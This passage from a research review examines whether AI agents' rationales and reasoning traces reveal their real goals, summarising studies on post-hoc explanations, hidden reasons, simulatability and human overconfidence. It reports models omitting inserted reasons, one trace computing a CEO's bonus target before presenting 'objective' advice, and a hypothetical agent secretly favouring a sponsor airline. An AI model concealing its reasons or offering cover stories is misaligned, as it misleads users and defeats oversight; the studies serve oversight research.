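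| Model | Item still on the list (extreme reason) | Item still on the list (plausible reason) | Model later gave the inserted reason (extreme) | Model later gave the inserted reason (plausible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted sentence, the item appeared more than 99% of the time, so the text of the trace clearly affected the answers. The explanations that followed often gave a different reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. These explanations are post-hoc, as is the one the traveller gets if she asks the agent why it chose airline A.

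Some of the low figures may be misleading. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only about responses that had dropped the item, and in another that they asked it about all 30,000 responses. If they asked it about all of them, the models were sometimes asked to explain an omission that hadn't happened. For DeepSeek-R1 with plausible reasons, the rate among lists that did omit the item could then be as high as 63%. With extreme reasons, it would still be only about 7%. The judge also applied a strict standard, so the researchers treat all their figures as lower bounds.

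All three models gave the extreme reason far less often than the plausible one. If this holds for real goals, explanations will be least informative about the goals that would worry people most. A preference for a sponsor falls between the two, less respectable than a concern about pseudo-science but much less alarming than hating humans. However, the inserted sentences came from the researchers, so a model that doesn't repeat a sudden outburst against humans may be failing to report its reasoning but isn't necessarily hiding an aim of its own.

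Hao and colleagues interpret the pattern as concealment, partly because activity that they associate with deception and sycophancy increased inside the models during these explanations. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) is more cautious about a similar problem in business advice. In one trial, a model considers whether a company should cancel a research programme, and the chief executive's bonus depends on operating income reaching 9.8 million dollars. In its reasoning trace, the model calculates that cancelling would save 75,000 dollars and lift projected income from 9.77 million to just over the target. It then writes that the assessment must be objective, and bases the case for cancelling on sunk costs and better near-term returns. Although this looks like a cover story, the study doesn't claim that models recognise a conflict of interest and then suppress it, because they could also mention the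 bonus openly and treat reaching it as a legitimate business reason. To find out whether the bonus influenced the advice, we would have to test whether the advice changes when somebody else stands to benefit.

The wording in an agent's context can also affect what it reports about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models an impossible data-submission task and had them rate their own distress from 1 to 7 each time they used a tool. One tool was described as resetting the model's "processing state" and relieving strain, though it did nothing for the task. After using it, the models reported 1.17 points less distress on average, and a tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. These reports were about states and may have no bearing on goals, but the result is a reason for caution if an agent describes its aim in the same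 words as its operator's instructions.

### Decisions that settle before the text does

Most of these tests used single answers, but *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that takes many actions. The agent, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, moved around a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. At each step it wrote a reasoning trace and then moved left, right, up or down.

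The researchers interrupted the traces at many points and forced the model to choose a move immediately. On average, the model gave the move it eventually made a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of a trace and 0.92 by the last quarter. Its preferred move changed about six times before settling, typically around halfway through the trace. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the text committed to a move. In all but about one in a thousand of these, the model's preference had settled before that point, usually by several hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Someone reading the second half of a trace may therefore see the agent apparently weighing options when it would already make the same move if forced to choose.

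An agent's stated reasoning can steer its actions without accurately recording when or why it settled on them. When Okcu and colleagues combined the description of one situation with part of the reasoning from another, the model mostly preferred the move that went with the borrowed reasoning. They also tried adding a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, the added sentence changed its preferred move every time. Even when the probability was 0.95 or higher, it did so in 62.5% of cases. Neutral sentences changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

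The "gap" in the paper's title measures how well an action fits what the agent appears to believe and want:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\,[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\,[g(T(s,a))].$$

Here $q$ estimates, from the model's internal activity, which situation $s$ the agent thinks it is in. $T(s,a)$ is the situation that action $a$ leads to, and $g$ is the value the agent seems to place on that situation, judging by its past choices. $R$ is zero if the agent makes the best move given its apparent beliefs and values, and it grows the further the agent's move falls short of that. On average, $R$ was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The improvement didn't seem to come from a more accurate picture of the grid, because the researchers could recover the agent's location from its internal activity less accurately after reasoning than before.

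These estimates are rough. The preferences that Okcu and colleagues inferred from the agent's choices predicted only 45.2% of its moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing. Inferring a goal from behaviour can also be difficult, even in a tiny world with a known task. Because the agent had no hidden goal, the study is better evidence of how reasoning relates to action than of whether reasoning would reveal a hidden goal.

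An agent's stated decision may be more reliable than its stated reasons. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that agents in a social simulation carried out the decisions they stated but often failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. But the apparent rate of mismatch between stated and actual decisions changed about tenfold depending on whether a simple program guessed the decision from the agent's prose or the agent marked it with a tag. For the traveller, this suggests that "I will book the 9.40 flight" deserves more trust than the reason the agent gives for booking it.

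### Explanations that help with prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this kind of research has focused too much on failures. As models become harder to sway with hints, hint tests have less to measure, whether or not explanations are getting more faithful. They propose asking instead how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

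In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer, along with another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two respects. It predicts what the first model will say about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

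$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

For example, if explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the predictor gains 9 of the 30 points it could have gained, so the NSG is 30%. A negative score means that the explanations lowered accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations made predictions of every model's answers more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users. Perfect scores weren't attainable because models sometimes answer the same question differently. But even for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would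 have allowed a score of 77.8%.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. In all five families, NSG was higher with the models' own explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This is good evidence that they contain something a model from another family couldn't supply. But around nine-tenths of the benefit remained with the borrowed explanations. In the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Wang proposes asking of any such result whether a system that merely told good stories about choices would have done as well, and here it would have done nearly as well.

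Some explanations misled all five predictors. Among the models whose rates the paper reports, this happened with about 15% of explanations from the smallest and 6% to 8% from most of the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although anyone relying on that principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again. NSG was lowest on moral dilemmas like this one, at 6.0%, and highest on diabetes, at 42.8%.

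Yet there was little sign that models were generally hiding something embarrassing. When models predicted people's incomes, changes to education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes to race, sex or age didn't. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the factors most relevant to the task.

The predictors in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. The gain in accuracy amounts to 14 more correct guesses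 out of 700 and might well be due to chance. The explanation always came in the second phase, so some of the extra confidence may have come from practice or a second look.

The model judges in the same study gained much more, about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge and 31 for a weaker one. They also had to decide whether GPT-4's answer could be inferred at all, so part of their gain may have come from declining less often. Even so, the difference is a reason not to assume people learn as much from an explanation as a language model does.

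People did best when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. Explanations sometimes misled them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this example to show that a persuasive detail can turn a correct guess into a wrong one. The hardest follow-ups reversed an assumption in the original question. People got 36% of these right without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

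### When interests conflict

As with other prediction tests, someone can get a high NSG while being wrong about the agent's goal, especially if the real goal affects the agent's choices only when two parties want different things.

Suppose that on 90 of 100 requests, the best flight for the traveller is also the one an agent favouring airline A would pick, either because airline A offers it or because airline A doesn't fly there. On the other 10, the agent books airline A at her expense. Without an explanation, she predicts 70% of the ordinary bookings and half of the conflicted ones, so she gets 68 right. Then she reads that the agent balances price and layover, and she believes it. Now she predicts all 90 ordinary bookings correctly and gets all 10 conflicted ones wrong. Her accuracy has gone from 68% to 90%, for an NSG of 69%, nearly twice the best in the study by Mayne and colleagues.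 On the conflicted requests alone, her NSG is −100%. (These numbers are invented too.)

The explanation in this example gives her a true belief about most bookings but misleads her about every booking that would reveal the agent's goal. She would not see this in the overall score, but she would see it in a separate NSG for the conflicted requests. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. Their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and the researchers leave open how faithfulness in that setting relates to faithfulness when a model does have such an incentive. The poor results on moral dilemmas suggest that the answer could vary a lot by subject, but those dilemmas didn't set a user's interests against a company's.

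## Do people who feel sure of an agent's goal identify it correctly?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from a goal identification test, in which people pick an agent's true goal from a list. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran one with agents that play the video game Ms. Pacman, and asked people how confident they were in every answer. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does.)

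### Four goals in one maze

In Ms. Pacman, the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts, and can briefly eat the ghosts after swallowing an energy pill. Towers and colleagues trained four agents with different rewards. The first earned a point for every dot it ate, the second earned a point for every energy pill and ghost it ate, and the third earned half a point for each moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point for each moment alive, so it did best by dying quickly. Human players don't normally try to die, and the researchers wanted to know whether people would recognise this goal.

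A hundred people from North America and the UK took part online. In each question they saw a moment from a game and an explanation of the agent's behaviour, then chose one of the four goals. Some explanations were videos of what the agent had done in a similar position during training. Others were reward forecasts, which used text and a chart to show how much reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps. Other explanations were plain-English descriptions of the agent's next action, or heatmaps of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action. Everyone answered four questions with each kind of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind.

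| Explanation | Correct | Answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Correct otherwise | How well it helped them understand the goal (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 46% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 34% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 30% | 3.50 |
| Heatmap | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 22% | 3.23 |

Guessing would identify the goal correctly 25% of the time. The confident answers are those that people marked "confident" or "very confident", and their accuracy can be calculated from the counts that Towers and colleagues published. Only the video raised accuracy clearly above chance for all four goals. The best participant identified the goals of only 9 of the 16 agents, and the worst identified one. Neither knowledge of AI nor familiarity with the game predicted who would do well.

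The next-action description is the closest of the four to a rationale, because people read it as ordinary prose. They were confident in 220 of their 400 answers, and about 28% of those were right. Of the 48 answers they marked "very confident", 10 (20.8%) were right, compared with the 12 expected from guessing.

The low accuracy is unsurprising, because the same move can serve many goals. If a sentence says that the agent will move left, the agent could be going for a dot, running from a ghost, or looking for a ghost to run into. People were overconfident, since a reader who noticed how little the sentence revealed would have been unsure most of the time, but people marked only 51 of the 400 answers "unconfident" or "very unconfident".

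Participants' ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to their accuracy. After each set of four questions, Towers and colleagues asked how well that kind of explanation had helped people understand the agent's goal. Few studies measure so directly how well people feel they understand a goal. People rated the next-action description almost the same as the video, although they identified the goal correctly far more often with the video. They were second most accurate with the reward forecast but rated it lowest. It was also the most technical explanation, so the ratings may partly reflect how easy each explanation was to read.

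People's confidence was some guide to their accuracy when the explanation was informative. With the video, people were right more often when they were confident, but with the next-action description they were not. Towers and colleagues describe accuracy with that description as falling with each step up in confidence, but much of that pattern comes from nine "very unconfident" answers, five of which were right. It is safer to conclude that, with the next-action description, confidence did not indicate whether an answer was right.

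No group in the study saw the game without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the next-action description made people more confident than they would have been from looking at the screen alone. But everyone saw all four kinds of explanation, in random order, so we can compare them. People answered confidently more often with the next-action description than with the reward forecast, but they were no more accurate. The way an explanation presents its content can therefore change how sure people feel without making them more accurate.

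Other limits make the exact percentages uncertain. Several participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the study had no attention checks after the questions began. The agents also played imperfectly, so some "wrong" answers may have fairly described what an agent tended to do, which is what "goal" means here, rather than what the researchers had trained it to do. None of the agents was a language model, and none wrote its own explanation.

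Towers and colleagues say that two earlier studies of agents trained on different rewards also found that people performed poorly but were highly confident. In one study, people said which of two agents they would prefer, and in the other, they said which rewards mattered most to an agent.

### Goals that nobody expects

Overseers worry about an agent with a goal that its user would never have guessed, and the agent that was best off dying is a mild version of this. People often thought its goal was something more sensible. Even with the video, only 45 of the 100 answers about this agent were right, while 28 gave its goal as energy pills and ghosts and 21 as survival. With the heatmap, the most common answer was that it was eating dots.

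With the next-action description, people chose survival 144 times, eating dots 111 times, losing a life 86 times, and energy pills and ghosts 59 times. Each goal was the right answer 100 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people would rather believe that an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than that it is trying to die. The numbers support this only weakly, because people chose energy pills and ghosts least often, even though that is a sensible way to play. They may have been avoiding goals that seemed complicated or unusual.

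People can also seem to recognize a goal because they choose that answer often. When they read the next-action description, they were right 46.5% of the time about agents whose goal was to survive, well above the rate for any other goal. But they chose survival in 36% of all questions, so they would have been right about roughly 36% of these agents even if they had ignored the descriptions.

The reward forecast made the strange goal much easier to spot. People identified the dying agent from its forecast 50.5% of the time, though they were close to chance on the other three agents. Only the dying agent's forecast contained negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. People can therefore recognise an unexpected goal if the explanation contains something that only an agent with that goal would produce.

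A language model that explains another agent's behavior may also assume the more natural goal. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 explain the moves of two simulated rescue workers, a medic and an engineer, in a building with 20 rooms. Some rooms contained victims, some of them hidden under rubble. Simple programs controlled the workers. A "rescue" program cleared rubble and treated victims as it found them, a "search" program explored every room first, and a "fixed" program followed a set path and ignored the rubble and victims.

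Some moves fit either searching or rescuing. For 20 such moves by workers that were searching, GPT-4 never identified the right strategy from only the current situation and a description of the task. Adding examples of the workers' past behaviour did not help, because GPT-4 treated the workers as rescuing. It identified the fixed program's strategy in at most 5% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by giving GPT-4 a simplified account of how the worker chose its moves. They trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the worker. For each move, they gave GPT-4 the questions that had led to it. If the questions were all about which rooms were unexplored, and none were about the rubble in plain view, GPT-4 could infer that the worker was searching. With this information, it named the strategy correctly for 90% of the ambiguous moves by searching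 workers and 80% of the moves by workers on a fixed path.

Without it, the explanations gave a purpose that made sense for a rescue worker but wasn't the one behind the move. A reader who also expects rescue workers to rescue people would have no reason to doubt these explanations.

### When explanations do help

Zhang and colleagues also tested people, and their results are among the best evidence in favour of explanations. Twenty-nine university students watched animations of the workers and predicted the next move. They then read an explanation, marked anything that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. GPT-4 wrote some of the explanations using the decision-tree questions and others using examples of past behaviour. The rest were bare lists of the questions or were written by a human expert.

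The students predicted significantly better with the tree-based explanations than with none. The size of the gain is unclear, because the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high according to the paper's main text and about 14 times as high according to its appendix. The students did about as well with the tree-based explanations as with the expert's. But that comparison depended on only 16 pairs of predictions in which only one of the two explanations led to a correct answer, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

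Having a second look probably doesn't explain the gain, even though the explanation always came after a first attempt. The students also got a second look with the example-based explanations, and under either version of the figures these helped no more than having no explanation.

When the students compared explanations side by side, though, they had no significant preference between the tree-based and the example-based ones. In interviews, some admitted that an example-based explanation didn't match the worker's strategy but said they liked it as much or more because it could be true of a worker with a different strategy. Such an explanation doesn't help anyone work out the actual worker's goal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people tend to be too generous in accepting explanations.

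Zhang and colleagues' study is too small to show whether the students could tell when GPT-4 had made something up. They found no significant relationship between the invented content in an explanation and what the students marked as wrong, and they take this to mean that people can't reliably detect such inventions. But the estimated odds ratio was 1.62, and its standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.3 to 10, so the students may have been useless at this or quite good at it. Invented content also had no significant effect on how well they predicted the next move, so some of the inventions may have been irrelevant to it.

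The study asked students to predict an agent's next move rather than identify its goal, and it doesn't report how confident they were in their predictions. The difference matters because it's possible to predict an agent's moves without knowing the reasons for them. Given example-based information about the workers on a fixed path, GPT-4 noticed that they kept going north and south and predicted at least 60% of their next moves correctly, but it never identified the reason for a move.

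Zhang and colleagues built the helpful explanations from a model of the worker's actual choices and checked how well the explanations matched the worker's strategy. An agent's own rationale may not be based on its choices or checked in this way, so readers who learn something from these explanations won't necessarily learn anything from an agent that describes itself.

### Sticking with a wrong prediction

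In *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers with a mistaken view of an agent's goal change their minds when an explanation contains evidence against that view. The study used a goal recogniser, a program that watches an agent's actions and infers what it is trying to achieve. The program watched three simulated planetary rovers move around and collect rock and soil samples, and estimated which of six missions they were on.

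Participants saw the same actions and rated how likely each mission was on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the missions again after seeing the program's prediction, and once more after reading an explanation of it. Every scenario had two correct missions, which nobody could tell apart using only the actions so far. The program's top two choices were both right in one scenario, only one was right in another, and both were wrong in a third.

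Some people read an "impact" explanation, which listed the program's preferred missions and the actions that had most influenced the prediction. Others read a "critique", which added an assessment of how well the prediction fit the evidence, and a third group read both. In one scenario, the program favoured missions 2 and 6. According to the critique, a rover's latest move didn't help with either, while everything the rovers had done so far contributed to missions 1 and 4.

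The researchers analysed 141 valid surveys. These are the average ratings for the correct missions among people who read only critiques:

| Program's prediction | After the prediction alone | After the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| Half right | 4.60 | 4.98 |
| Wrong | 4.23 | 4.23 |

The group that read both kinds of explanation showed a similar pattern. Impact explanations had no significant effect on any measure, and neither kind significantly lowered the ratings of the wrong missions. When the program was wrong, the critique gave people evidence of the error, but on average their views stayed roughly the same.

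Yet people who saw both kinds of explanation side by side rated critiques better on five of six qualities, including how well they helped people judge how likely each mission was and when to trust the AI. The two kinds were rated about equal on the sixth, the amount of irrelevant or misleading information. The researchers suggest that people may prefer longer explanations whether or not they absorb the content.

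When the program was right, only the ratings of the correct missions rose, so people became somewhat better at telling them from the wrong ones. This counts in favour of explanations. In those cases the critique added only a sentence saying that all the actions fit the predicted missions. That sentence appeared only when it was true, so it gave people a good reason to be more confident.

The participants may partly explain the disappointing result for wrong predictions. They were paid online workers with no particular interest in rovers, and the researchers acknowledge that these workers may not have been very engaged. People rated the correct missions about 0.2 points higher for each extra minute they spent on a critique. More careful readers might do better, though slower readers may also differ in other ways. The researchers also wonder whether their critiques were critical enough.

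The study tests knowledge of goals against a right answer. However, the rovers never gave their own reasons, because the text came from fixed templates and was about another program's guess.

### When explanations don't raise confidence

The first part of the claim about rationales is that they make people feel they understand an agent better. Two studies that included people who received no explanation suggest that not every kind of explanation has this effect.

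Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied agents that store their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. Such an agent can look up its reasons in the same structure that determines its actions, so its explanations are faithful, whereas a language model's may not be. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive explanations (why the agent did one thing instead of another), and a third got none. After exclusions, the analysis covered 104 people.

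Neither full nor contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complicated. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with median scores of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. In one of the six scenarios, people also felt they understood more after reading contrastive explanations than full ones.

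These results are evidence against a general rule that explanations make people more confident. They don't show whether explanations affect people's feeling of understanding, because Winikoff asked about that feeling only when people had received an explanation. Participants also didn't have to answer a question about the agent's goal.

A contrastive explanation can also leave out the agent's goal. Winikoff describes an agent that fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the office kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts, including that it wanted kitchen coffee and that Ann, who has a coffee machine in her office, was out. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer has only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. The answer omits the desire for coffee because either card would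 have let the agent get it. This makes sense if the person asking already knows about the coffee, but someone who doesn't could find the shorter explanation satisfactory and still not learn the goal.

The other study, *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* by Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), is about a display of an agent's beliefs. People moved a worker towards one of four numbered stations while an AI agent tried to infer which one they were heading for and bring the right tool. Some people could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and some couldn't see it at all. The final sample had 279 people.

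The groups did not differ significantly in the number of steps they took, the time they needed or their satisfaction. According to the paper's subtitle, however, sharing this information boosts people's perception of collaboration. That conclusion comes from participants' written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. For instance, 36% of the people without the display expressed confusion about the agent's behaviour, while many with the display described deliberately adjusting their route to influence it. Such comments may reveal something that rating scales miss, but they are weaker evidence than a difference in the ratings would have been.

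The display showed the agent's guess about the person's goal, and the agent's own goal was not at issue. Amitai and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which a robot or an AI agent communicated its own intentions. People trusted the robot or agent more when it did this, but the teams performed no better. These results are closer to the pattern in the claim, although performing well as a team is different from knowing the agent's goal.

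### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies gave people a language-model agent's own account of its actions and then tested whether they could identify its goal. A limited search found no 2026 experiment that does this, though one may exist.

The closest match from 2026 is Hong and Roth's experiment, in which GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy. But GPT-4 was not explaining a series of actions, and people had no hidden goal to identify. The small gain in accuracy also depended on how the researchers had produced the follow-up questions. When the follow-up added background facts to the original question, the explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. On the 300 follow-ups that language models had written freely, people got 160 right without the explanations and 159 with them. Results from a test of whether people can identify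 an agent's goal could depend just as much on the choice of cases.

The results of the Ms. Pacman study may not apply to language-model agents' rationales. The descriptions in that study covered the agent's next action and didn't mention a goal, so people had to guess it, and their accuracy was close to chance. A language-model agent will often name a goal, so readers who believe it could do much better than chance if the rationale is faithful, or much worse if it isn't.

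## Do reasoning traces make people more confident without making them more accurate?

The experiments on language models' reasoning text concern trust in answers, and no participant had to work out an agent's goal. But in several of them people read the model's own reasoning, which they did not do in the studies of rovers and game-playing agents. Some of these experiments also compared those readers with people who saw only the answer.

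### Judging exam answers

The study by Palod and colleagues comes closest to testing the claim, because it compares several kinds of rationale with no rationale. Participants judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Four of the answers were correct. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the working but could rarely solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

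Each of the five groups had 25 people. The first saw only the answer, the second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read a one-sided justification from another model, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer, also from another model.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ |
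|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, using the formula for discrimination given earlier.

Reading a trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative". People accepted 64.5% of all answers when they read a trace and 57.3% when they saw only the answer, but nearly all of the increase came from right answers. Acceptance of right answers rose from 60% to 75%, while acceptance of wrong ones stayed at 54%. (Other figures in the paper imply that it rose from 53% to 55%, which makes little difference.) If the traces had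 only made people more willing to accept answers, acceptance of wrong ones should have risen too. Traces improved discrimination about as much as the arguments for and against did, and people judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either, compared with 53.8% when they saw only the answer.

The one-sided justification comes closer to making people more confident without making them more accurate. People who saw it accepted 58% of the wrong answers, more than any other group, but it raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones.

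Palod and colleagues also say that traces and justifications significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But their own figures show that false trust was higher with only the answer (47.3%) than with the trace (41.9%) or the one-sided justification (43.9%). They suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations helped the other groups do so.

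The results include no significance tests, and the groups were small. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent puts the trace's effect on acceptance of right answers between 2 and 28 percentage points. Its effect on overall accuracy could range from a 3-point loss to a 16-point gain. Each person made eight judgements, so the true ranges are probably wider. The study therefore can't establish that traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones, though it supports that view more than the view that they don't help.

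This result is mixed evidence for the claim. Applied to answers, the claim is that traces make people more willing to believe the model but no better at telling when to believe it. Traces did make people more willing, but the best estimate suggests that they also made people better at telling when to believe it.

People who said they couldn't solve a problem also did well with the traces. They are the group most like a traveller who can't check an agent's reasons. They judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 58.9% when they read the trace, the highest figure for any group. But people who had some idea of how to solve a problem did best with the arguments for and against, and people who already knew the solution did best with the answer alone. These comparisons rely on even smaller samples, so the differences may be due to chance.

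Other research does find that explanations make people accept more wrong answers. A 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, found that language models' explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions. An earlier study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations from other kinds of AI made people more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. Neither study tested the long traces that reasoning models now produce.

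### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues favour explanations that argue both sides. People who read them accepted wrong answers least often, 7 percentage points less than people who saw only the answer and 11 points less than people who read a one-sided justification. They also accepted right answers 7 points more often than the answer-only group. The summary also improved both figures, by about 6 points for right answers and 3 for wrong ones, although Palod and colleagues say that no other kind of explanation did.

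It isn't obvious why arguing both sides would help. In the paper's example, R1 correctly evaluates an integral. The argument for its answer goes through the derivation. The argument against it is a list of mistakes that somebody could have made, such as misapplying a symmetry property or forgetting a factor of one half, with no claim that R1 made any of them. A reader who can't check the derivation learns little from such a list, except perhaps that the answer might be wrong. If the answer were wrong, however, the model writing the objections might find the real mistake.

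Whether this format is best also depends on how often the model is wrong. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong to study unreliable models. If nine out of ten answers were right, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would judge about 72% of answers correctly with the trace, 66% with arguments for and against, and 59% with only the answer. The trace would do best because people who read it accepted more of the right answers. But someone who has to catch rare, serious errors should care more about how many wrong answers people accept, and they accepted fewer with arguments for and against than with the trace.

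### Solving problems with an AI's help

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people in the US work on ten logic problems with a chatbot's help. The problems were in the style of the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, and another saw each answer with a short summary of the chatbot's reasoning. A third group read the full reasoning trace first and could then press a button to see the answer.

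The researchers chose problems on which the chatbot would get exactly five out of ten right. After each problem, people rated their confidence in their own answer from 0 to 100. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved correctly.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
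| Confidence in own answers (0–100) | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 18.9 | 22.2 | 26.5 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Hedonic appeal (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The last row shows how interesting and exciting people found the chatbot.

Neither full reasoning traces nor summaries made people significantly more confident in their answers, and all three groups gave similar estimates of their scores. The people who read full traces were the most overconfident because they solved fewer problems and didn't notice. Only they were significantly more overconfident than the people who saw just the answers.

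The poor result for full traces may also be due to the model that wrote them. Fernandes and colleagues used GPT-5 for the other two groups, but its full traces aren't available, so they used a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, for this one. The two models got the same number of problems right, but they may have written differently and made different mistakes. The button could have affected the results too. The fairest comparison is therefore between the group that saw summaries and the group that saw only answers.

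In that comparison, people solved about the same number of problems but trusted the AI more when they read summaries. The difference in trust was modest but statistically significant, at 0.22 on a five-point scale. This resembles the pattern in the claim, but trusting an AI isn't the same as feeling that one understands it, and the study didn't measure how well people felt they understood the chatbot.

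Reasoning text didn't help people recognise their own mistakes either. In each group, Fernandes and colleagues estimated the chance that a person would rate one of their right answers more confidently than one of their wrong ones. It was 0.59 with answers alone, 0.59 with summaries and 0.56 with full traces, where 0.5 would mean that confidence carried no information. They also calculated the Brier score, which treats confidence as a forecast of being right:

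$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Here $c_i$ is a person's confidence in answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The average scores were 0.289 with answers alone, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces. Someone who left the slider at 50 for every problem would have scored 0.25, which is better than all three averages.

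People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while using AI tended to be slightly more overconfident than others, including in the group that saw no reasoning.

### Does enjoying the chatbot lead to overestimation?

Fernandes and colleagues then looked for a path from reading traces to overestimating one's score. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. They considered two candidates, trust in the AI and hedonic appeal. The size of each indirect path is

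$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b,$$

where $a$ is how much the trace raises the candidate and $b$ is how strongly the candidate predicts overestimation, holding the other candidate and the kind of text constant.

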